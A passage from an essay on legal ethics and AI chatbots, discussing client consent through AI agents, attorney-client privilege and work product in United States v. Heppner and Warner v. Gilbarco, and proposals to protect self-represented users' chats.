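A client must give informed consent to a conflict, and it is also legally unclear whether she has done so if only her AI agent read about it. The rule that a client knows what her legal agent knows may not extend to software. Most states have a statute under which an electronic message can count as received even if no person has seen it. That may be enough for a delivery notice, but consent to a conflict requires understanding. It is sensible for the agent to filter out routine disclosures and tell the client about any real conflict in a sentence or two, so that she can decide whether to consent.

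### Confidentiality and *United States v. Heppner*

Loyalty also limits what a professional may do with a client's secrets. A lawyer generally may not reveal them, or use them against the client, without informed consent. Attorney-client privilege also stops courts from forcing the lawyer or the client to disclose their confidential discussions of legal advice. A chatbot's owner normally has only the obligations in its privacy policy and in general privacy law. Federal health privacy law covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover a consumer chatbot.

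Bradley Heppner, an executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. Prosecutors later accused him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defences and afterwards shared their contents with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude. The FBI seized the documents when it arrested him. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that the prosecutors could read them.

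Judge Rakoff gave three reasons why the privilege didn't apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Because his lawyers had not told him to use it, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and when prosecutors asked Claude, it replied that it couldn't give formal legal advice. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant who helps a lawyer sometimes does.

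Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had prepared these documents on his own.

A week before that opinion, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan had protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT as work product. The two rulings are partly compatible, although the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts them. The Michigan case was civil, and the federal civil rules protect material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. When a party has no lawyer, the party's own legal thinking is also the only legal thinking there is to protect. A tenant who plans his own defence with ChatGPT may therefore be able to keep his notes from the landlord, at least in federal court. But if he tells the chatbot that he broke the boiler himself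 before any lawsuit is in prospect, neither doctrine is likely to protect that admission.

Lawyers disagree about *Heppner*. The law firm Steptoe considers it consistent with earlier ethics opinions, and a commentary for the Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association defends it. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and a threat to the legal help people can get from AI. They ask whether a defendant would lose the privilege by using an AI translator to talk to a lawyer.

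Their example weakens the second reason. Email companies also store messages and hand them over when the law requires it, yet people don't usually lose the privilege by emailing their lawyers. The first reason is harder to answer, because Heppner was not talking to a lawyer through Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that this reasoning also applies to some business services that let employees who aren't lawyers ask legal questions.

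Lawyers who use AI have to protect their clients' secrets from its developer. Formal Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a system that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

Rakoff also quoted the view that privileges depend on a trusting relationship with a licensed professional "who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline." A statute like Warner's would impose some of those duties, and deregistration would be a form of discipline, though the relationship would still not be with a human. Congress or a state legislature could instead protect chats in which people without lawyers prepare their own cases. For now, the safest way to keep chats about a case private is to have a lawyer direct them, but people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer don't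 have that option.
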